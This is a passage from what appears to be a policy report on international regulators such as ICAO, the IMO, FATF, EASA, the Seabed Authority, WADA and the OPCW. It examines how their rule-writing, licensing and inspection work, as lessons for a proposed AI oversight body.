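Countries with higher scores seem to have fewer deaths. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research body, quotes an earlier ICAO report that found a correlation between effective implementation and accident rates, apparently without controlling for other factors. Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that fatality rates fell as compliance rose, and that this held regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its commercial aviation. A later version by Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), *International standardization compliance in aviation*, again linked fatalities to compliance, and also to national income and population.

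Allowing for wealth and size removes the most obvious objection, that rich countries can afford both good regulators and new aircraft. But a competent government could still produce good audit results and safe flights separately. A study of this kind also compares different countries, so it cannot show that auditing a particular country made its flights safer. That would require following the same countries before and after their audits.

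Even that would be difficult, because fatal crashes are rare. Worldwide, the number of fatal accidents on scheduled commercial flights fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, but deaths rose from 296 to 387. One crash in 2025 killed 260 people. A small country with a poor regulator can go many years without a fatal crash. An ICAO chart compares the actual number of accidents since 1975 with the number there would have been at the lowest rate recorded between 1975 and 1999. The gap is large, but ICAO acknowledges that technology and other safety measures contributed to it.

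### American and European restrictions on airlines

Publicity is the main pressure that ICAO itself can apply. In March 2006 the heads of national aviation authorities agreed to make the public more aware of deficiencies, hoping that governments would then comply faster (Flight Safety Foundation, 2008). ICAO also publishes a "significant safety concern" when it finds a serious failure that a government has not corrected promptly. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, this is a judgement on the country's oversight and does not necessarily mean that any particular airline is unsafe.

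The United States started its own assessments in 1992, two years after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials visit foreign aviation authorities and judge them against ICAO's standards. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, they look at the country's law, the authority's funding, the training of its inspectors, its record of solving problems, and whether the country has the political will to comply. If a country fails, its airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add any, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers.

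The EU goes further. Since 2006 it has published a list of airlines banned from flying there, and it can ban every airline from a country whose regulator it does not trust. Ratajczyk cites writers who see both schemes as a response to ICAO's weak enforcement. Access to two very large markets gives governments a reason to meet ICAO's standards.

Thailand's experience shows how the audit and the penalties can work together. In early 2015 ICAO's auditors found serious faults in how Thailand certified its airlines. Japan and South Korea soon stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. ICAO published a significant safety concern in June, and the FAA lowered the country's safety rating in December. Thailand set up a new aviation authority and made its airlines qualify for their certificates again. ICAO withdrew the concern in 2017, but the FAA did not restore the rating until 2025. Japan and South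 Korea might not have known about the problem without the audit, and their restrictions and the FAA's gave Thailand more reason to hurry, though it's impossible to say how much longer the changes would have taken otherwise.

As with certified AI, the penalty is weakest against the country whose industry matters most. The United States can restrict Thai airlines with little harm to itself, but few countries could restrict American airlines without serious harm to themselves.

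Auditing a regulator is also a poor way to catch a single bad product. The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017, and two of the aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people. ICAO's auditors examine how a regulator works but do not recheck its aircraft designs, so the programme was unlikely to find the fault. After the second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the aircraft first and the United States was among the last to follow. Each country's power to refuse an aircraft that another country had approved was the safeguard that worked. That power would be less useful against the imaginary company Halden, because its model could do harm during training or testing, before other countries had a finished product to keep off their markets.

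### Rules, flags and port inspections at sea

The IMO, the UN agency for shipping, oversees treaties on safety, pollution and crew training. Its members once had to accept each amendment to the safety treaty explicitly, and several sets of amendments to the 1960 version never came into force because too few governments acted. The 1974 version introduced "tacit acceptance", under which a government's silence counts as consent. After a two-thirds vote in the IMO's safety committee, an amendment to the technical rules takes effect on a fixed date unless objections come from more than a third of the treaty's parties or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage.

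A government that objects to an amendment in time is not bound by it. It can also exempt some ships, or accept different equipment that it considers equally effective, and report this to the IMO. It can even stay out of a treaty, but this doesn't necessarily help its shipowners, because countries that have joined apply the rules to every ship in their ports, whatever its flag.

The country where an owner registers a ship, called the flag state, certifies it and enforces the rules on board. Many owners choose a "flag of convenience", a registry open to foreigners, for its low taxes and fees or lighter rules on crews. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands together have registered over two fifths of the world's tonnage, although few of the owners live there. If one flag state becomes strict, an owner can move to another. Critics have long expected flag states to keep lowering their standards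 to attract owners, and countries could do the same if AI developers could choose which one licensed them.

The IMO began voluntary audits of its members in 2006 and made them compulsory in 2016. Auditors from other countries visit about once every seven years. They check whether the government has put the main treaties into its law, supervises its ships, inspects foreign ships in its ports and oversees the private firms that do some of this work for it. The government then prepares a plan to correct the faults. The IMO gives no score like ICAO's, and the public mostly sees summaries that do not name countries, so a shipper would find it hard to use the audits to choose a flag.

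The IMO cannot penalise a government that fails, but ports can penalise ships that fly its flag. European maritime authorities agreed in Paris in 1982 to coordinate their inspections, and other regions later made similar agreements. The authorities in each region share results, inspect ships from flag states with poor records more often, and detain dangerous ships until the owners repair them. They can also ban repeatedly detained ships from the region's ports.

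These inspections now give owners good reason to choose a flag whose ships are rarely detained, because a detained ship earns nothing and may deliver its cargo late. Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which both run open registries, have usually done well in the port authorities' rankings. Open registries are therefore not always bad, and competition between regulators can improve standards if somebody else measures the results and penalises poor ones.

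Banning ships from ports works less well when they can avoid the strict ones. Many of the old tankers that carry Russian oil in defiance of Western sanctions have moved to small registries such as Gabon's, and some fly flags they have no right to use. A ban from European ports matters little to an owner who doesn't plan to use them. Similarly, a threat to exclude an AI model from certified markets would have little effect on a developer that expected to sell it elsewhere, or on a government that wanted it for its own use.

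### Private bodies that write the rules and certify the ships

Classification societies, such as Lloyd's Register in Britain and DNV in Norway, do much of the technical work in shipping, rather than the IMO or governments. They write detailed rules for hulls and machinery, check each ship's design, inspect the ship during construction and regularly afterwards, and issue a certificate. Insurers and charterers usually insist on this certificate. Most flag states also authorise the societies to inspect ships and issue the certificates that the treaties require.

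A classification society therefore comes close to combining standard-setting, inspection and licensing, although the flag state remains legally responsible. This has some of the benefits that defenders of a single AI body expect. A surveyor who finds cracks in several ships of the same design can report them to the colleagues who write the hull rules. The society can also employ specialists that a small flag state could not afford.

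The shipowner or shipyard pays for all this and can go to another society, so a society that insists on expensive repairs risks losing a customer. In December 1999 the tanker *Erika* broke in two off Brittany and polluted a long stretch of the French coast. The Italian society RINA had certified the ship, which had switched from another society the previous year. RINA was criminally convicted over the pollution, which is unusual, and France's highest court upheld the conviction in 2012.

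Several checks reduce this danger. The leading societies' association sets common requirements and, when a ship changes society, requires the old society to tell the new one about unfinished repairs. Port authorities record how often they detain ships certified by each society. Since 2016 the IMO has required the societies' construction rules for large oil tankers and bulk carriers to meet its goals, and it audits the rules to check that they do. The AI companies that signed the White House Accord also choose and pay their own auditors, but they face no equivalent of port inspectors, who can examine a ship themselves and detain it.

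### Evaluating governments on dirty money

The G7 countries set up FATF in 1989. It has no founding treaty and only about forty members, but through regional bodies more than 200 countries and territories have committed themselves to its forty Recommendations. These include making money laundering a crime, finding out who really owns a company, and requiring banks to know their customers and report suspicious payments. The members adopt changes by consensus, and most of the countries that have to follow the Recommendations have no vote of their own.

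FATF has no opt-out procedure like ICAO's. A country may apply simpler rules where it can show that the risk is low, and should apply stricter ones where the risk is high. The Recommendations are not legally binding, so a government could ignore them, but it would do badly in its next evaluation.

In a "mutual evaluation", experts from other countries study a country's laws, then spend about two weeks interviewing officials, police, banks and others. They rate the country's technical compliance with each Recommendation, which mainly depends on whether the necessary laws and powers exist. Since the round that began in 2014, they have also rated effectiveness on eleven outcomes, such as whether courts convict money launderers and confiscate their profits. All members then discuss the report, and FATF publishes it.

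FATF rates countries much higher on technical compliance than on effectiveness. In its 2022 review, it found that 76 percent of countries had satisfactory technical compliance, up from 36 percent in 2012. But about 97 percent of the countries evaluated had only low or moderate effectiveness ratings for preventive measures in banks and other businesses. ICAO's figures also show laws improving faster than enforcement. FATF deserves credit for measuring this difference openly, though its effectiveness ratings are assessors' judgements and don't directly measure crime either. Nobody knows how much money criminals launder, so it's difficult to say whether countries with good ratings have less money laundering.

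A country with poor enough ratings gets a period to improve. If it makes too little progress, FATF may place it on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", usually called the grey list, and agree an action plan with its government. The country leaves the list after inspectors confirm on site that it has carried out the plan. A separate black list is for the most serious cases, such as North Korea and Iran, where FATF asks members to take countermeasures, which it does not do for countries on the grey list.

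### What the grey list costs

Banks and investors nevertheless react to grey-listing. In an IMF working paper, *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, Kida and Paetzold (2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of a country's GDP. To account for other influences on investment, they used machine learning to select from a large number of country characteristics.

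*Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a study from the Inter-American Development Bank, finds a much smaller effect. Using banking transactions and data on capital flows, it estimates that banking and capital inflows fall by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. If the fall lasted all year, the same country would lose $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion. A second method, which compares flows just before and after FATF announces a listing, shows a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. This is good evidence that the announcement itself matters, because a country's laws do not get worse on the day of the announcement. The effect on money leaving the country is smaller and less certain.

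In *The Bankers' Blacklist*, Julia Morse, a political scientist who contributed a historical chapter to Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), explains how this pressure reaches governments through what she calls market enforcement. Banks have to judge the risk of customers in countries they know little about, and FATF's list gives them an easy way to do it. They ask customers in listed countries for more documents, delay their payments or refuse their business. Local banks and companies then have a reason to press their own government for reform. Morse found that listed countries were more likely to make terrorist financing a crime in the way FATF wanted, especially if they depended heavily on international lending.

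Regulation adds to the market pressure on listed countries. The EU has its own list of high-risk countries, which closely follows FATF's, and European banks must apply extra checks to business with countries on it. Morse also measures success by whether a country passes a new law, which is the easiest step for governments to take. Pakistan, which was on the grey list from 2018 to 2022, went further. A court there convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of terrorist financing in February 2020, just before FATF met to discuss the country. The timing suggests that pressure can lead to real prosecutions, but also that governments may choose them with the next meeting in mind.

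Critics call much of this box-ticking. Banks file enormous numbers of reports to protect themselves, and governments copy laws they lack the staff to apply. Much of the harm falls on poor countries. When a foreign bank decides a small market is not worth the risk, honest companies lose access to dollars and migrants pay more to send money home. Some governments have also used rules against terrorist financing to restrict charities they dislike. Rich countries such as Iceland and the United Arab Emirates have been on the grey list too, but the United States never has, even though its 2016 evaluation gave it the lowest rating for transparency about company ownership.

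FATF accepted part of this criticism. In 2024 it decided to concentrate on its own members, on richer countries and on countries with large financial sectors. It will normally review the least developed countries for listing only if they pose a significant risk, and it will give them two years instead of one to improve before it decides. These changes should reduce the harm, but they also make the system depend more on FATF's willingness to list powerful members.

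### Whether the audit or the penalty does the work

Governments probably act mainly because of the penalty. Capital flows respond to the listing itself, and countries that depend on foreign banks seem to reform faster. Most flag states worried about port inspectors long before they had to undergo an IMO audit. But penalties should be based on reliable information, which audits often provide. Without ICAO's findings, Thailand could more easily have dismissed Japan's restrictions on Thai airlines as protectionism. The United States gathers its own evidence by sending assessors, which few countries can afford to do.

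Some of the largest improvements in ICAO's regional scores over the past decade were in West and Central Africa, where the score for the airworthiness of aircraft rose from 53 to 78 percent. South America started from higher scores, and several of them fell. It is hard to tell whether African scores rose because the countries had more room to improve, because ICAO had a special plan to help them, or because the EU had banned many of their airlines.

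Researchers could compare countries with similarly bad audits but different exposure to penalties. If countries whose airlines never fly to Europe or the United States correct their faults as quickly as those whose airlines do, the corrections are due to the audit and the assistance that follows it. Researchers could also compare countries that just qualified for a FATF review with those that narrowly avoided one. Both groups have been through the same evaluation, but only those under review face an immediate threat of listing.

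*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* notes that firms may adjust during the evaluation, before any listing. This timing does not settle why they adjusted, because they may have learned something useful from the evaluation or merely expected to be listed. Governments that pass laws shortly before the assessors arrive may have the same mixture of motives.

The IMO may offer the best test of whether audits themselves have an effect. Its audits follow a schedule, so a country's turn does not depend on a recent disaster, and port inspectors treat its ships much the same before and after the audit. If ships from newly audited flag states had fewer detentions than ships from countries still waiting, the audits would have made the difference. Detention rates also come from inspections of the ships, whereas FATF and ICAO mostly judge their progress by their own ratings of countries.

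## What happened where one body held all three functions

ICAO, the IMO and FATF audit governments but leave them to issue permits. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), the International Seabed Authority and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) come closer to the full combination that Scher and colleagues want for AI. All three write rules, grant some form of permission and check compliance, but none does all of this alone. EASA needs the European Commission to turn its drafts into law, the Seabed Authority shares supervision with the countries that sponsor mining companies, and WADA leaves most drug testing to national agencies and sports federations.

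### What EASA can do without the Commission

EASA started work in 2003 and covers the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Under the EU regulation that defines its powers (EASA 2018), it drafts technical rules and the Commission adopts them as binding law. The Commission may not change the technical content without first coordinating with the agency.

EASA also issues detailed specifications on its own authority. These don't bind manufacturers in general, but when a manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves an aircraft's design, EASA decides which specifications the design must meet. The applicant must satisfy this list, called the "certification basis", to get the certificate. So EASA shares the writing of general rules but has the main say over the rules for a particular aircraft.

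National authorities still license most pilots and airlines. EASA issues type certificates and supervises the companies that hold them. Its investigators can demand documents, question people and enter premises, although they need a court's permission where national law requires it. EASA cannot impose fines itself, but it can ask the Commission to fine a company up to 4 percent of its annual turnover. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

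EASA's inspectors also visit national aviation authorities and report to the Commission, which can take a country to court. In late 2014, after EASA had found faults at Germany's aviation authority, the Commission told Germany to correct them. Press reports said the faults included too few staff, which affected the supervision of medical checks. Four months later, a Germanwings co-pilot with a history of depression deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing everyone on board. Nobody has shown that a better-staffed authority would have stopped him. But EASA had no power to correct the faults itself, so its role with national regulators is to audit them, much as ICAO does.

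### The Boeing 737 MAX, from application to grounding

The American FAA issues the original certificate for an aircraft that Boeing designs, and EASA then "validates" that certificate under an agreement between the EU and the United States. EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) describes this process for the 737-8, the first version of the MAX. Boeing applied to both regulators on 28 June 2012 to amend the existing 737 certificate, since the MAX was a new version of an aircraft that first flew in 1967.

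EASA then had to settle the certification basis, which it calls a major challenge because old and new requirements both applied. One rule let Boeing assess some inherited systems against the standards in force when those systems were new. Boeing used this rule for the cockpit's warning system, where the latest standard would have led to a modern, centralised one.

Next, EASA's engineers examined how the design met the requirements, without repeating all of the FAA's work. They concentrated on differences between European and American rules and on the main new features they knew about, such as the larger engines and the electronically controlled wing spoilers. They also looked at the wiring and at how pilots would handle unreliable airspeed readings. In March 2017, four years and nine months after the application, the FAA certified the aircraft and EASA validated it.

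The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), new software that could automatically push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor, got too little attention. EASA writes that nobody had adequately told the agency that it was new or critical. On 29 October 2018, a 737-8 belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board, after a sensor had given false readings. On 7 November, the FAA ordered changes to the flight manual so that pilots would know how to respond if this happened again, and EASA endorsed the order the same day. A second aircraft crashed in Ethiopia four months later.

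By relying on the FAA, EASA therefore lost the chance to find the fault before the aircraft entered service, and perhaps another between the crashes. A full European examination might still have missed it. EASA had chosen to examine the wiring and the procedure for unreliable airspeed the first time, but only later found problems with both.

### What EASA's own review added

EASA grounded the MAX on 12 March 2019, two days after the second crash and a day before the FAA. This time it did its own work. EASA (2020) put the effort at around twenty experts over around twenty months, or up to 33 years of one person's work. They audited Boeing and a supplier, flew the aircraft and tested failures in simulators. Besides checking the repair to MCAS, they looked for similar faults in the rest of the flight controls. Several changes followed:

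- A failure in one bundle of wires could have moved the aircraft's tail surface without any command from the pilots, so Boeing had to separate the wires before the aircraft could fly again.
- Simulator sessions confirmed that the old procedure for unreliable airspeed gave pilots too much to do. The new procedure lets them switch off a distracting stall warning by pulling a circuit breaker.
- Boeing had not properly tested how sensor failures would affect certain landing approaches that need very accurate navigation. EASA ran its own tests, found the results unconvincing and prohibited these approaches.
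- Boeing's calculation of how low pilots could use the autopilot assumed that they would notice a fault within half a second. EASA made it a full second.

Boeing also agreed to improve the sensor system later and fit the improvement to aircraft already in service. EASA was describing its own work, and Boeing and the FAA were examining some of the same faults, so the list may overstate EASA's share of the credit. The restriction on landing approaches is the clearest example of a European test leading to a European decision.

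The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020. EASA waited until 27 January 2021, when it issued a directive with its own conditions. Nobody may operate the aircraft in Europe except as that directive requires (EASA 2021). The EASA engineers who found the faults could turn their findings into conditions without persuading a separate licensing authority, which is the advantage supporters of a combined AI body expect. This mattered less when the MAX was first grounded, because Britain, France and Germany had each closed their airspace to it shortly before EASA acted.

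EASA's director, Patrick Ky, told a committee of the European Parliament that under the 2011 agreement with the United States his agency had become less and less involved in projects the FAA approved. AIN's *EASA Clears Boeing 737 Max for Return to Service* (2021) reports that he promised a more independent role. Before the 737 Max crashes, EASA had all three functions for European aircraft but left much of the inspection of American aircraft to the FAA. A combined AI body could also come to rely on another regulator's inspections if rechecking a laboratory's models seemed a waste of scarce experts.

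### Thirty contracts and no mining rules

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond any country's jurisdiction. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, this seabed and its minerals are the common heritage of humankind. About 170 countries and the EU belong to the Authority, but the United States does not.

The Authority's Council of 36 countries adopts the mining rules, and the Assembly of all members approves them. A Legal and Technical Commission of 41 experts reviews applications from companies and supervises those that get a contract. If the Commission recommends a new applicant's plan, the Council can refuse it only with a two-thirds majority that includes a majority in each of its interest groups, which favours approval. A member country must also sponsor each company and make sure it complies.

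There are about thirty exploration contracts and none for commercial mining. The Council extended six exploration contracts in March 2026 (International Seabed Authority, 2026) and three more in July.

The Authority has rules for exploration but has been working on rules for commercial mining since 2014. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that the Council again failed to finish them in July and will resume work in March 2027. Countries still disagree about how to share the income and whether the rules should cover every kind of seabed deposit or only nodules, which are lumps of metal-rich rock on the sea floor. Forty-six countries want a moratorium or a precautionary pause.

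The delay also weakens the contracts the Authority has already granted. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026), the Commission's chair told the Council that many contractors were spending much less on exploration than planned and gave the missing mining rules as their reason. A licensing body can issue permits before its standards are finished, but the holders then have little reason to do the work.

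Inspection is the least developed of the three functions. The Convention calls for a staff of inspectors, but the Authority has no standing inspectorate, though exploration contracts let it send people aboard a contractor's ship. The Commission mainly reads the annual reports that contractors write about themselves. Its chair says most contractors carry out their plans satisfactorily, but some have answered the Commission's questions badly or not at all. In July the Council was still negotiating what inspectors of commercial mining would do. African countries want standards for inspection and remote monitoring in place before anybody applies to mine.

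### A regulator that would earn royalties

If mining begins, companies will pay the Authority royalties. Most of the money is meant to benefit humankind, with particular attention to poorer countries, but under the Convention the Authority's own running costs are paid first. The Authority also has an operating arm, the Enterprise, which is supposed to mine the seabed itself, perhaps in joint ventures. The Enterprise still consists of little more than an interim director-general, who takes part in the talks on the mining rules. Of all existing institutions, the Authority is the most similar to the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, which would have owned the uranium it controlled.

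Critics see a conflict of interest in this and in the conduct of past officials. In 2022 The New York Times reported that the Authority's staff had given valuable data about areas reserved for developing countries to a company that is now part of The Metals Company (TMC), a Canadian mining firm. The Authority replied that it had handled the data lawfully. In 2023 a German state secretary accused Michael Lodge, then Secretary-General, of taking the pro-mining side in the Council's debates, an accusation Lodge rejected. More broadly, the Authority argues that member states, not its staff, make the decisions, and that the Convention itself gave it the job of both managing the minerals and protecting the environment.

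This defence is partly convincing. An institution eager for royalties would not have spent twelve years on the rules, and governments that oppose mining have been able to slow them down. The prospect of income could still influence smaller decisions, which get less attention. The Authority seems aware of the problem, since its Council is discussing a policy to protect whistle-blowers. But Swissinfo's *Tiefseebergbau* reports that in July the Assembly again postponed an overdue review of whether the Authority serves humanity as a whole, and gave mining companies provisional observer status.

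### A competing licence from Washington

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up seabed mining, including in international waters, under an American law of 1980. In January 2026 the US ocean agency, NOAA, issued a rule that lets a company apply for exploration and mining permits together. TMC's American subsidiary applied the next day for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). TMC's subsidiaries from Nauru and Tonga already have contracts with the Authority for parts of this area. Three other companies have applied for American exploration licences.

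The United States stresses that it has accepted applications but not yet approved any. TMC's subsidiary expects an answer by the end of March 2027.

The Authority responded in July 2025 with an inquiry into whether contractors were breaking their obligations. The Commission asked Nauru Ocean Resources (NORI), the TMC subsidiary that Nauru sponsors, for more information by 31 May 2026. When NORI asked in April what the questions meant and what legal basis they had, the chair answered that the Commission was not in session. NORI and its Tongan sister company then sued the Authority in the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. The case was the Chamber's first between contractors and the Authority. *Institutional Discretion, Due Process and the Common Heritage of Humankind* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) calls it the first judicial examination of the limits of the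 Authority's discretion.

On 18 July the judges unanimously let the inquiry continue. But they ordered the Authority to follow due process and to explain its questions well enough for NORI to answer them (International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, *Seabed Disputes Chamber Delivers Its Order*, 2026). The judges can rule on matters such as whether the Authority's procedure was fair, but not on how it uses its discretion.

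Two days later, the Council extended NORI's expiring fifteen-year contract by five years. Greenpeace called this a dangerous precedent. Several European governments said the extension would not limit what the Authority could do after the inquiry. Refusing it over an unproven breach would have been hard to defend in front of the same judges. The result still looks weak, because the Council gave the Commission until the end of its second meeting of 2027 to send the companies the explanations they are owed, and TMC may already have an American permit by then.

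The American route has put the Authority under pressure from two sides. China told the Council that agreeing on mining rules would be the best answer to countries acting alone, while environmental groups said that the Authority was not ready to supervise mining because it could not discipline explorers. The Authority now has to consider that a company it treats strictly may leave, since the same applicant can hold the Authority's contract and ask another government for a licence to mine the same ground.

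### The accredited laboratory in Moscow

The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), founded in 1999, writes the World Anti-Doping Code and the list of banned substances. It does not license athletes. Its closest equivalent to licensing is accrediting about thirty laboratories, and other laboratories generally may not analyse samples under the Code. WADA checks whether some 700 sports federations, Olympic committees and national agencies follow the Code, but these bodies collect most of the samples and bring most of the cases. WADA can appeal against their decisions to the Court of Arbitration for Sport.

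Russia's anti-doping laboratory in Moscow took part in the cheating. WADA had doubts about it in 2013 and threatened to suspend its accreditation, but let it keep working. At the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, the laboratory's staff and the security service replaced athletes' dirty urine with clean urine at night. Shortly before a WADA team visited Moscow that December, the laboratory's director, Grigory Rodchenkov, had 1,417 samples destroyed.

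WADA's own checks did not uncover the scheme. Vitaly Stepanov, who worked for the Russian anti-doping agency, had been sending WADA information since 2010, but the Code then gave WADA no power to investigate. He and his wife, a runner, told their story to the German broadcaster ARD, which aired it in December 2014. WADA then appointed a commission that confirmed much of it. Rodchenkov, who had fled to the United States, described the Sochi operation to The New York Times in 2016. Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor whom WADA appointed to investigate, concluded that more than 1,000 Russian athletes had been involved in or benefited from the cover-up.

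WADA's powers grew during the affair. In 2016 it could only recommend that the International Olympic Committee (IOC) keep Russia out of the summer games in Rio de Janeiro. The IOC left the decision to each sport's federation, and more than 270 Russians competed. Under rules that took effect in 2018, WADA could propose penalties for a national agency, and those penalties became binding unless the agency took the case to the arbitration court.

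WADA was not always strict with its new powers. In September 2018 it readmitted the Russian agency before it had received the Moscow laboratory's data, and many athletes objected. The data arrived late, and WADA's experts found that somebody had deleted and altered parts of it. WADA banned Russia from competing as a country in major events for four years. The arbitration court confirmed in 2020 that Russia had broken the rules but halved the ban, and many Russians still competed under the initials of their Olympic committee. The data also helped federations punish more than 200 athletes.

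### Twenty-three Chinese swimmers

The dispute over the Chinese swimmers is about WADA's judgement, because this time WADA had the test results. At a competition around New Year 2021, 23 swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a heart drug that can improve endurance. The Chinese anti-doping agency found traces of it in the kitchen of their hotel, concluded that they had eaten contaminated food and punished nobody. It informed WADA in June 2021. WADA decided not to appeal, and the public heard nothing. Several of the swimmers won medals in Tokyo that summer.

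When The New York Times and ARD revealed the case in April 2024, WADA said it had found no scientific basis for disproving contamination. The amounts were very small, and the swimmers had stayed in the same hotel. Its outside lawyers had advised against an appeal. WADA asked Eric Cottier, a retired Swiss prosecutor, to review the case. He found no sign that WADA had favoured China and considered the decision not to appeal reasonable. He also found that the Chinese agency had not followed all the required procedures, and recommended changes to how WADA handles such cases.

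Travis Tygart, who runs the US Anti-Doping Agency, objected that WADA had chosen the reviewer and written his instructions. Those instructions were narrow. Cottier had to decide whether WADA had shown bias and whether its decision was reasonable, but not whether the contamination story was true. Nobody has explained how a prescription heart drug got into the kitchen. Critics also compared the case with that of the Russian skater Kamila Valieva, who tested positive for the same drug in December 2021. WADA did appeal in her case and won a four-year ban. Unlike the swimmers, she had no group of teammates with the same result and could not point to a contaminated kitchen, but WADA could have explained this publicly much earlier.

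Cottier's findings are good evidence that WADA did not corruptly favour China, at least on the files he saw, but weaker evidence that it was careful enough. In January 2025 the United States withheld its 2024 contribution of about $3.6 million, the largest from any government. WADA replied that its finances and independence would survive.

### Four possible explanations

EASA has recovered from its failure over the MAX, the Seabed Authority hasn't finished its main task, and WADA has persuaded nearly every sport to adopt one code but has had great trouble enforcing it on powerful countries. Several differences between the three organisations might explain these results.

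| | EASA | Seabed Authority | WADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Mostly fees from companies it certifies; the rest mainly from the EU | Members' dues and contractors' fees; royalties if mining starts | Half from the Olympic movement, half from governments |
| Legal backing | Binding EU law | A treaty without the United States | A private Swiss foundation; sports bodies sign its code, and a UNESCO treaty commits governments to support it |
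| Outside review | Appeal board, EU courts, Commission evaluations, foreign regulators | A court that cannot judge its use of discretion | An arbitration court, and reviewers WADA appoints |
| Technology | Mature | No commercial mining yet | Established tests, but cheats keep finding new methods |

The source of a body's funding explains the least about how it behaved. EASA depends more than the other two bodies on money from the companies it regulates, yet it imposed conditions on Boeing that the FAA had not. Whether a company can go elsewhere seems to matter more than who pays. A manufacturer can't take its fees to a rival European regulator, whereas the owner of the *Erika* could change classification societies and TMC could turn to the US government. Unreliable payment is a separate problem. In July 2026, 49 members of the Seabed Authority were at least two years behind with their dues.

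Legal backing fits the record better. WADA offers a rough comparison within one organisation. In 2016 the IOC could ignore WADA's recommendation on Russia, but by 2019 a penalty stood unless a court changed it. The Seabed Authority has strong legal powers over its contractors, but they are much less effective once a company can get a permit from a country outside the treaty. But EASA's authority comes from a union whose members had accepted common laws and a common court for decades, so a new global body couldn't get the same authority just by copying EASA's articles.

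Outside review may do more to correct failures than to prevent them. EASA's review of the FAA's work improved the MAX, but only after both crashes. Journalists exposed both of WADA's scandals. At the Seabed Authority, the first contested court case protected a contractor from unfair questions. That is a proper job for a court, but it does not test whether the Authority is too lenient.

The maturity of the technology probably explains much of the difference in rule-writing. EASA inherited standards that national authorities had developed over decades of flying and accidents, while the Seabed Authority has to regulate an industry that has never operated. But some of the Seabed Authority's longest arguments are about sharing money, which better science won't settle. Drug testing was fairly mature when the Moscow laboratory cheated, and the problem there was dishonest staff.

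Three cases are too few to separate these explanations. EASA has the strongest law, the most outside review and the most mature technology, so any or all of these could account for its better results. Flying in Europe was also fairly safe before EASA existed. The tasks differ so much that "success" means something different in each case, and it is easier to tell whether an airliner is safe than whether a sport is clean.

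Comparisons within one organisation would be more informative. EASA is now writing rules for electric air taxis, which take off vertically and have almost no commercial record. It has the same legal powers and answers to the same courts as it does for airliners, so only the technology differs. If EASA certifies air taxis on a reasonable timetable and they prove safe, the newness of seabed mining would be a poor excuse for the Seabed Authority's delays. If EASA is also delayed, that would be a warning to anyone who wants to license an even newer technology.

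## Whether the functions work better in separate bodies

The record of EASA, the Seabed Authority and WADA is hard to judge without a comparison group. Three arrangements are designed to keep some of the functions separate: the Chemical Weapons Convention, bank supervision in the euro area, and the certification of products and companies.

| | Who writes the rules | Who grants permission | Who inspects |
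|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Member states, in a treaty and its lists | National authorities | Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) |
| Large euro-area banks | EU legislators; the European Banking Authority (EBA) drafts the detail | European Central Bank (ECB) | ECB, with national supervisors |
| Certified companies | Standards organisations | Certification bodies, by issuing certificates | The same certification bodies, under the eye of accreditation bodies |

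All three separate standard-setting from inspection, but two of them leave inspection and permission together.

### How the OPCW inspects

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons, and its 193 members must destroy any they have. The ban covers every toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon. Three lists of chemicals in the treaty, called schedules, determine what countries have to declare and where the OPCW's inspectors routinely go.

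Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous substances, such as nerve agents. A country that plans a new laboratory to make them must describe it to the OPCW at least 180 days before work begins, according to the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020). Each year, the country declares what it expects to make and, afterwards, what it made. Inspectors visit to check these declarations.

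The American Chemical Society describes routine inspections as cooperative events. By June 2014 the OPCW had carried out more than 5,500 and visited over 2,000 of some 5,000 declared industrial sites. For 2025 it planned 200 industry inspections but only six missions to take and analyse samples (OPCW, *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference*, 2025). Inspectors therefore mostly check whether a country has described its declared sites correctly.

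The OPCW does not license chemical companies. In Britain, for example, a government department handles licensing under the treaty, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. But 62 OPCW members have only partial national legislation or none, so its inspectors work alongside some governments that could not punish an offender under their own law.

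*Article IX* of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, which can cover undeclared sites. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory. The inspected country may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the team arrives at its border. It can protect secrets unrelated to the treaty, but it can't refuse the inspection. The OPCW's 41-country Executive Council can stop an inspection only by a three-quarters majority, within twelve hours.

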